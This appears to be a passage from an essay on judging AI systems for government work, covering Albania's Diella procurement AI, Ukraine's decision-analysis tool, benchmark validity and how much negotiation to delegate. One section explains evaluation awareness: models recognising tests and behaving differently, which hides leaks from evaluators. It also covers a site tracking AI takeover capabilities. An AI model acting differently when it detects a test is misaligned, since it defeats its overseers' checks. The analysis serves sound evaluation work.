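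In autumn 2026, Rama presented a new system in which a central body buys on behalf of ministries. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, an official account, states that technology will support every step but people will make the decisions. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that the AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella will keep a file on each business so that bidders don't have to collect the same papers every time. A second AI system, Gjoni, will handle a range of procurement processes. Rama said that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand. AI would have a much smaller role than in the video, but a more sensible one to start with.

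The starting date is unclear. In September 2026, the economy minister said the target for using AI in procurement was autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. A month later, ABC News (Albania)'s *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) quoted the same minister as saying it would begin within the autumn.

The government wants lower costs, more automation and more transparency, but it doesn't seem to have announced a target for any of them. The numbers it has released count use. 24-ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* lists over 3 million interactions, 160,000 documents issued with the chatbot's help and 20,000 interactions a day. These figures all come from the service for citizens, so they don't measure whether state contracts went to the right firms. As of late 2026,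 the government had apparently published no results for procurement.

Any future results will also need an independent check. Prosecutors are investigating managers at AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella, on suspicion of rigging tenders (competitions for contracts) for a criminal group. 24-ore's *OCCRP*, an account of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that no court has convicted them and that the suspect tenders don't include Diella's own development. But the agency that runs an AI can usually alter the AI's data and records, so evaluators would need copies that the agency can't change.

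### Ukraine's analysis of government decisions

Ukraine is testing an AI that analyzes government decisions. Oleksandr Borniakov, the acting minister for digital transformation, described it in an interview in April 2026. Officials enter every government decision into the system, which produces a table showing who gains and, separately for citizens and businesses, whether the effect is positive, neutral or negative. Borniakov expects that the prime minister and the speaker of parliament will eventually get a brief like this on every bill and decision, according to Minfin's *ШІ допомагає аналізувати робочі проєкти та ініціативи Кабміну* (2026).

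People still make the decisions. UNIAN's *Штучний інтелект оцінює рішення уряду, чи будуть вони корисні для громадян* reports that Borniakov said nobody could rely on the results yet. He doesn't appear to have said how accurate the tables would have to be before ministers could use them. No results seem to have followed by late 2026. 24tv.ua's *Майбутнє без помилок* claims that the system already shows great potential for finding hidden interests and corruption risks, but gives no example.

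The ministry could test the tables fairly cheaply, because they contain checkable claims. It could select 200 decisions made after the model's training data ends and have economists rate their effects without seeing the tables. A year later, it could compare the economists' ratings and those in the tables with data on prices, wages and tax receipts. It should also score a program that always answers "neutral", because most decisions may have no noticeable effect on citizens.

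Even accurate tables might not change what the government does. To test this, the cabinet office could randomly choose half of all draft decisions and send ministers the table for those. Evaluators would then count how many drafts in each half ministers changed before approval, and how many decisions the government had to correct within a year. If the tables help, ministers should change more of the drafts that came with one, and the government should have to correct fewer of those decisions.

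### Why time saved becomes the measure

Governments can measure usage and time saved quickly. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*, Microsoft's dashboards tracked how much staff used Copilot in the Department for Business and Trade's trial. A survey can produce a figure for minutes saved before a three-month licence runs out. Time saved is also one of the few measures that applies to both press officers and economists, so a government can add up the minutes, value them using staff salaries and compare the total with the price of the licences.

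Calculating the minutes saved by AI doesn't require agreement on what makes a good policy. Parker (2026), of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, writes in *Measuring up* that public value is both crucial and difficult to define. Unlike figures on time saved, results on quality can also embarrass a department, because they may show how many of its decisions were wrong.

Time saved is a poor measure of the quality of officials' work, and the two can conflict. For example, the purchasing official who saves the most time may be approving the AI's recommendations without reading the bids.

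The figures from procurement are more impressive, but they still don't show whether AI improved the quality of the work. According to the OECD, a Korean system that drafts requests for bids cut preparation time by 70 per cent and achieved 99.9 per cent compliance with the rules. The OECD gives no earlier compliance rate, and a request can follow every rule but specify the wrong thing. Brazil's Alice, which searches purchases for signs of fraud and error, analysed nearly 191,000 purchases in 2023 and prompted 203 audits of contracts worth €4.15 billion. It also helped cut the time for an audit from 400 days to 8.

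The Brazilian figures show that Alice finds contracts for auditors to examine, but not how many of the 203 were faulty or how many faulty ones it missed. Auditors could estimate how many it missed by examining a random sample of the purchases it didn't flag. If 2 per cent of the sample had serious problems, Alice would have missed about 3,800 such purchases in a year.

### Measuring the quality of purchasing decisions

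Procurement is one of the better places to test an AI's effect on decisions, because states buy things constantly and keep records of what they pay. A trial in the 40 purchasing offices could use the following measures, among others.

| Measure | What it could show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Winning price as a share of the estimate | Whether the state pays less | A firm can bid low and charge for extras later; officials can inflate the estimate |
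| Number of bidders | Whether firms expect fair treatment | Firms can submit sham bids for each other |
| Appeals upheld | Whether an outside body finds that the wrong firm won | Firms may be afraid to appeal |
| Recommendations that officials reverse | How often people find mistakes in the AI's advice | The rate is also low if nobody checks |
| Final cost and delivery | Whether the winner did the job | Results can take years |

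Companies may withdraw appeals because they have been threatened. Gerond Meçe, an Albanian technology entrepreneur, said that men abducted him in August 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Prosecutors suspect the group that profited from the tenders. If such threats work, the number of appeals falls, which would look like an improvement in a trial that counted only appeals.

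Appeals are also rare. If an outside body overturns 4 per cent of awards and the AI would reduce that to 3 per cent, evaluators would need about 5,300 contracts in each group to detect the difference, by the same formula as for treaties. Every contract has a price, so evaluators can usually detect a change in prices with far fewer contracts. If they reported final costs alongside prices, they would also catch firms that bid low and charge more later, at least for contracts short enough to finish during the trial.

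An independent audit office should run the trial, since neither the agency that built the AI nor the offices that use it would welcome a bad result. The auditors would choose the measures and assign the groups by lot before the trial began. They could then re-examine a random sample of awards from both groups without knowing which involved the AI. This would cost more than counting appeals, but it could uncover a rigged contract even if no losing bidder dared to complain.

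## Judging whether AI can take on a role

The river ministry can't run a trial like the one in the purchasing offices, because it has only one treaty to sign. It has to use a model's scores on other tasks to infer how the model would negotiate, and this inference is reliable only to the extent that those scores predict how the model would perform in the actual negotiation.

### What a good score predicts

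A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Imagine that people's scores on a negotiation exercise have a correlation of 0.3 with how well they later negotiate at work. (The 0.3 is invented.) If we express both as standard deviations from the human mean, the best straight-line prediction is

predicted performance = correlation × score

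A candidate who scores 2 standard deviations above the mean has beaten about 98 per cent of people on the exercise. Their predicted job performance is only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, better than about 73 per cent of negotiators. Candidates with the same score will vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95. Here are the chances for a candidate with a score of 2, if exercise scores and job performance both follow a bell curve.

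| Correlation | Predicted performance | Chance of being above average at the job | Chance of being 2 or more above the mean at the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 74% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | over 99% | 25% |

Employers can still benefit from a hiring test whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, because they hire many people and the average hire improves even if many individual choices turn out badly. A ministry that picks one model for every negotiation makes a single choice, so it has no other choices to make up for a bad one.

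Adding a second test helps most when it measures something different from the first. If two tests each have a correlation of 0.3 with performance and none with each other, their combined score can have a correlation of 0.42 with performance. If the two tests have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, that figure falls to 0.35. Five benchmarks that all reward careful reading may therefore predict performance little better than one of them does.

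### Why the correlation may not hold for AI

This arithmetic assumes that the AI belongs to the group in which the correlation was measured. Among people, a test often predicts job performance because both depend on the same experience. An official who can explain water law has usually spent years in negotiations between governments over water, and has learned there when to keep quiet. A model can learn the law from text without learning when to keep quiet in a negotiation.

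Correlations among people also fail to show the importance of abilities that nearly everyone has. Any serious candidate for chief negotiator can remember what the other side promised last month, so memory explains little of the difference between candidates, and selection tests don't need to cover it. A model that forgot the promise would fail at the job for a reason the tests weren't designed to detect.

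METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half of the time. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. For making coffee in a real kitchen, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about two minutes. Nearly everyone who can write software for an hour can also make coffee, so a programmer's job interview doesn't need to test for it, but an AI's skill at software is weaker evidence that it can do other tasks.

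The ministry would need to compare many AI models' test scores with their results at real work to see how the two are correlated. It can't assume that the correlation would be positive, since the newest models with better science scores tended to get worse results in Back Bay Battery. A correlation can also weaken over time. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that developers and models adapt to whatever evaluators measure, so every benchmark should expire unless someone shows that it still measures what it was meant to.

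### Forecasting as a stand-in for political strategy

Evaluators sometimes have to use a proxy without knowing what it correlates with. For example, the website TakeOverBench tracks capabilities an AI might use to take power. Its *Political strategy* page defines this capability as the social modelling and planning needed to gain and use political influence among many actors, and measures it with ForecastBench.

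The site acknowledges that ForecastBench doesn't measure political strategy directly, but gives three reasons for using it. Forecasting is a fundamental part of strategic planning, nobody knows how well games such as Welfare Diplomacy correspond to real politics, and there are few alternatives.

Those are fair reasons to track forecasting, but the label promises much more. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on which AI abilities matter most for catastrophic risk, divides real-world strategic capacity into at least three parts:

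- modelling and predicting the world, especially individuals and groups;
- social skills, including persuasion, delegation and building coalitions;
- planning and gathering resources over years, and adjusting as things change.

ForecastBench tests some of the forecasting ability the role requires, but someone who correctly gives a coalition a 70 per cent chance of collapsing may not know how to hold it together.

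In April 2026 the site's top score was 23 per cent, for GPT-5, on a scale where the best forecaster in the data gets 100 and the worst gets 0. GPT-4.5 scored 21 per cent when it could see the crowd's forecast and 6 per cent when it couldn't, so most of its "political strategy" score came from other people's predictions. The newest model on the list dated from August 2025, and within months other systems had roughly matched superforecasters, though critics dispute how much that means. For a site meant to warn people about dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is at least as serious a problem as one that is too high.

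### From software to other work

The best-known extrapolation from test scores to jobs relies on METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, which uses the time skilled people take on a set of tasks to estimate the task length at which each model succeeds half of the time. It found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

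METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its estimates on software tasks, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't show that a model can do any two-day job, such as drafting a treaty, half of the time. Even within software, the time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

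Software that passes its tests may also be unfit for use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), the comparison that Relins and Birks cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38 per cent of the time. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged none ready to use. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the evidence about test-passing code is very limited. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair code that had passed, about a third of the time the original programmers had needed for the whole task.

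A larger study avoids several of these weaknesses. METR (2026) had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 pieces of code by five models, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each piece. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human contributions that their projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68 per cent. METR scored the models relative to that figure, so a model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would score 34/68, or 50 per cent. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI code that passed the tests.

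The models in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The result is a reason to be careful about inferring from a test score that a model can do a job. The river ministry's first task card also has an automatic check, which measures the share of claims that their sources support. A map of the actors could pass it while leaving out the one lender who can stop the dam.

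### Whether uncheckable skills are harder to train

Some researchers think that skills like negotiation will lag behind programming because developers can't train a skill without a way to check it. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts a task many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This works well for code and mathematics, where marking takes seconds, but a treaty that takes ten years to succeed or fail gives a developer almost nothing to train on. If this is right, political skill will improve more slowly for the same reasons that it is hard to measure, and scores on checkable tasks will increasingly overstate it.

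METR's latest results fit this argument. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the time horizons with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models continued to improve quickly at some tasks but remained weaker at those requiring judgement. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. That result counts less against the models if the same staff would also have rejected many first drafts by human researchers.

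In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a program can mark, and that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply. OpenAI's internal time horizon, the length of task that models complete with 80 per cent success, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in extrapolations from METR's chart. This evidence is valuable because it comes from real work, but staff choose which tasks to give the models. If they give better models messier tasks, the measured horizon can stay short while the models improve.

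A separate METR study found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at nearly twice their earlier pace. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Outsiders can't easily judge by how much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

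There is also good evidence against a hard barrier. In the 2025 comparison, METR saw the model make partial progress on documentation and code quality, which the tests didn't check, and thought such skills might be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point. In the study with maintainers, the acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores did. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, the gap fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a slower trend. On GDPval, which includes work a program can't grade, such as slide decks, expert graders also came to prefer newer models' work or call it a tie far more often within about a year.

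Ozzie Gooen argues in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025) that programming itself includes qualities that nobody can fully verify, and that models are getting better at those too. Developers can use a second language model as the judge when no program can mark an answer, but METR considers how well this works an important open question.

The evidence fits a delay better than a permanent barrier, at least for skills that experts can grade reliably. Negotiation is harder to judge because hardly anyone has checked experts' grades against what later happened to the treaties. If a developer trained a model to please such graders, its grades would rise whether it negotiated better or only sounded better.

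### When a model recognises the test

Every test discussed so far relies on the assumption that the model behaves in the test as it would at work. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, undermines that assumption. Gasser and colleagues compare it with the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker's software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software, but a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

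Models could already tell tests from ordinary use fairly well in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues showed them transcripts of both kinds. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Newer models are probably better at it. A model that recognises a test can change its behaviour, though it won't necessarily do so.

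A model that can recognise tests may appear much safer than it is. For example, a model might reveal its government's negotiating limits in 10 per cent of real negotiations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, evaluators will see a leak in only 1 per cent of them. They have about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no leak in 100 tests, and would then calculate an upper bound on the leak rate of about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Running 10,000 tests would give a more precise estimate, but it would be close to 1 per cent when the real rate is 10 per cent.

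The error can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that takes a crisis simulation for a game may launch missiles that it would advise a real government not to launch.

The best remedy is to make the test match the real work. If the ministry gives a model the same documents and instructions that its desk officers get each morning, and nobody acts on the answers, the model has little evidence that it is being tested. This is easy for research and drafting. For negotiation, the ministry would have to fake months of convincing messages from an upstream government, and one wrong date could reveal the test.

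### Competence that no test shows

A weak proxy is weak evidence whether a candidate does well or badly on it. If test scores have a correlation of 0.3 with negotiating skill, a candidate who scores 2 standard deviations below the mean still has about a one in four chance of being an above-average negotiator. It is therefore a mistake to hire or dismiss a model because of its result in a card game.

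Poor results can also come from how an evaluation is set up. The models in METR's study with maintainers might have produced acceptable code after a round of comments. An AI that writes a poor memo from two lines of instructions might write a good one if it could ask the minister three questions. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do have to give it the tools, feedback and time that a person in the role would have.

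Whether it is worse for a test to overrate or underrate an AI depends on how the result will be used. Overrating is the greater danger for a ministry about to appoint an AI negotiator, but underrating is the greater danger for a security service assessing what a hostile government could do with the same model. Underrating also harms a poor country with no experienced water lawyers if it leads the country to turn down a competent AI, because the alternative may be an official who has never negotiated a treaty.

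### Three positions

Pozniak and Sania would limit AI to bounded tasks under human supervision. They argue that evaluators often can't verify the outcomes of foreign policy and should check the intermediate steps instead. They also want every evaluation to specify where human responsibility can't pass to a machine. This approach gives people a chance to catch a mistake in one task before it ends up in a treaty.

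Human oversight of AI relies on supervisors who notice mistakes. Relins and Birks argue that general-purpose AI erodes this oversight, because it does the analysis that would have prepared a person to object and presents its conclusions persuasively. They recommend that police forces pause its operational use until there is adequate evidence. A ministry that goes ahead anyway should at least test whether its supervisors catch planted errors.

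Gooen would judge AI more the way we judge people. We trust columnists, advisers and executives who have never passed a validated test of judgement, and he expects most prominent people would refuse to take one. He proposes minimum standards for an "AI intellectual", a system that does strategic analysis. It should forecast about as well as Metaculus forecasters who spend ten hours on a question, rarely contradict itself, almost never invent facts, and disclose possible conflicts of interest. Other AI systems should also try to find its flaws. He expects trust to grow gradually as such systems prove useful.

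Gooen's comparison with hiring is a good answer to anyone who demands proof from an AI that they have never demanded from an ambassador. The best bots have arguably come close to the forecasting standard since he wrote. The comparison is weaker where it relies on abilities that people share. An employer who hires an official with a thin record can still assume that the official will remember last month's meeting, but can't assume this of an AI. A flawed model may also do wider harm than a bad hire, because many ministries may use it. The systems Gooen describes mostly analyse and advise, so his case supports using AI as an adviser more than letting it sign treaties.

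Some critics oppose benchmarking political judgement at all. Pozniak and Sania describe these critics' concern that a benchmark oversimplifies contested political choices and detaches people from the moral questions in them. A minister could also cite a benchmark score when giving AI a decision that no score could justify handing over. Pozniak and Sania reply to the critics that their own proposal covers only limited tasks.

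The critics are right about overall scores, since the choice of measure decided which of the two river treaty drafts won. Their position is much weaker as advice to a ministry whose officials already use AI, because without tests those officials would have only the supplier's claims and their own impressions. Whether a model invents sources is not a contested political question, and it would be negligent not to check.

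### Four levels of delegation

The river ministry can therefore ask how much of the negotiation the evidence justifies handing over to an AI, rather than whether an AI can negotiate.

| Level | What the model does | Evidence the ministry needs | Can the ministry get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Maps the actors and writes options for dry years | Scores on the task cards; how many planted errors officials catch | Yes, in weeks |
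| Recommending | Names the best option and gives reasons | Blind expert comparisons on past disputes; how often officials reject bad recommendations | Mostly, in months |
| Acting under review | Writes to the upstream delegation once a negotiator approves each message | Long exercises against experienced negotiators who try to trick it; the error rate after review | Partly |
| Deciding alone | Accepts or rejects terms without approval | A long record of comparable treaties with very few disasters | No |

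The ministry needs the least evidence to let the model write drafts, because officials can check them against documents. It needs more to let the model make recommendations, since a recommendation can be bad even if every statement in it is true, and the experts who grade it may overlook the same things the model did. The ministry could collect the missing evidence at little risk by having the model record a recommendation in a sealed file, which officials would open only after the chief negotiator had chosen.

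At the third level, safety depends on both the model and the reviewer. If 5 per cent of the model's messages contain a serious mistake and the reviewer catches four out of five of these, one message in a hundred still goes out with a serious mistake. Over 200 messages, that is two mistakes on average, and the chance of at least one is about 87 per cent if mistakes are independent. If months of good messages make the reviewer careless and the catch rate falls to three in five, the average doubles to four. The ministry should compare these figures with the mistakes that its human negotiators make, which may not be rare either.

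The AI could begin with messages that are easy to correct, such as requests for river-flow data, while people handle offers of water. Any approval should lapse when the supplier updates the model.

For the fourth level, the ministry would need about 300 independent negotiations without a disaster to rule out a disaster rate above 1 per cent. It has negotiated only one such treaty in forty years, so the evidence cannot support letting an AI decide alone on this treaty, however good the AI is.

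That conclusion doesn't apply to every decision about the river. Once the treaty exists, an AI could build the right sort of record within a few years by setting the weekly water releases from minor dams, where an engineer can reverse a bad decision the following week.

### The right to decide

Even a perfect record would show only that an AI is good at the job, and being good at a job doesn't give anyone the authority to do it. The best water negotiator in the world might be a retired engineer from a third country. The downstream government could hire her as an adviser, but she couldn't bind its citizens to a treaty, because they never gave that power to her or to anyone who appointed her. A foreign minister who answers to parliament does have that power, even if he is a clumsy negotiator.

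Authority matters most where the choice depends on whose interests come first. Evaluators can test whether a model correctly predicts that draft A will dry out the estuary in August, but not whether the farmers' harvest is worth more than the villagers' fish. Pozniak and Sania add that foreign policy often harms people who can neither vote the government out nor move away. Unlike the fishing villages, which have a few seats in parliament, people across the border have none.

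Gooen is less worried about delegation. He points out that we leave the design of our electrical devices to engineers without feeling that we have lost control, and he expects that as AI gets better at making and explaining governance decisions, many of them will become just as uncontroversial. Questions such as how to forecast a drought may well go this way. But we leave electrical devices to engineers because we agree on what the devices should do. Farmers and fishing families disagree about how the river should be used, and a more competent AI could tell them exactly what they would lose under each choice without giving either side a reason to accept the loss.

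Governments hand decisions to bodies that voters can't directly remove, such as central banks and arbitration panels. They can do so legitimately when a law defines the task, sets limits and provides a way to take the power back. The downstream parliament could delegate to an AI in the same way. It could itself decide how to divide the dry-season water among farms, city and estuary, then let the AI choose the weekly releases that best achieve that division. It would also need to name an official who can overrule the AI, so that a farmer who lost a crop to a bad release would have someone who must explain it and can change the next one.
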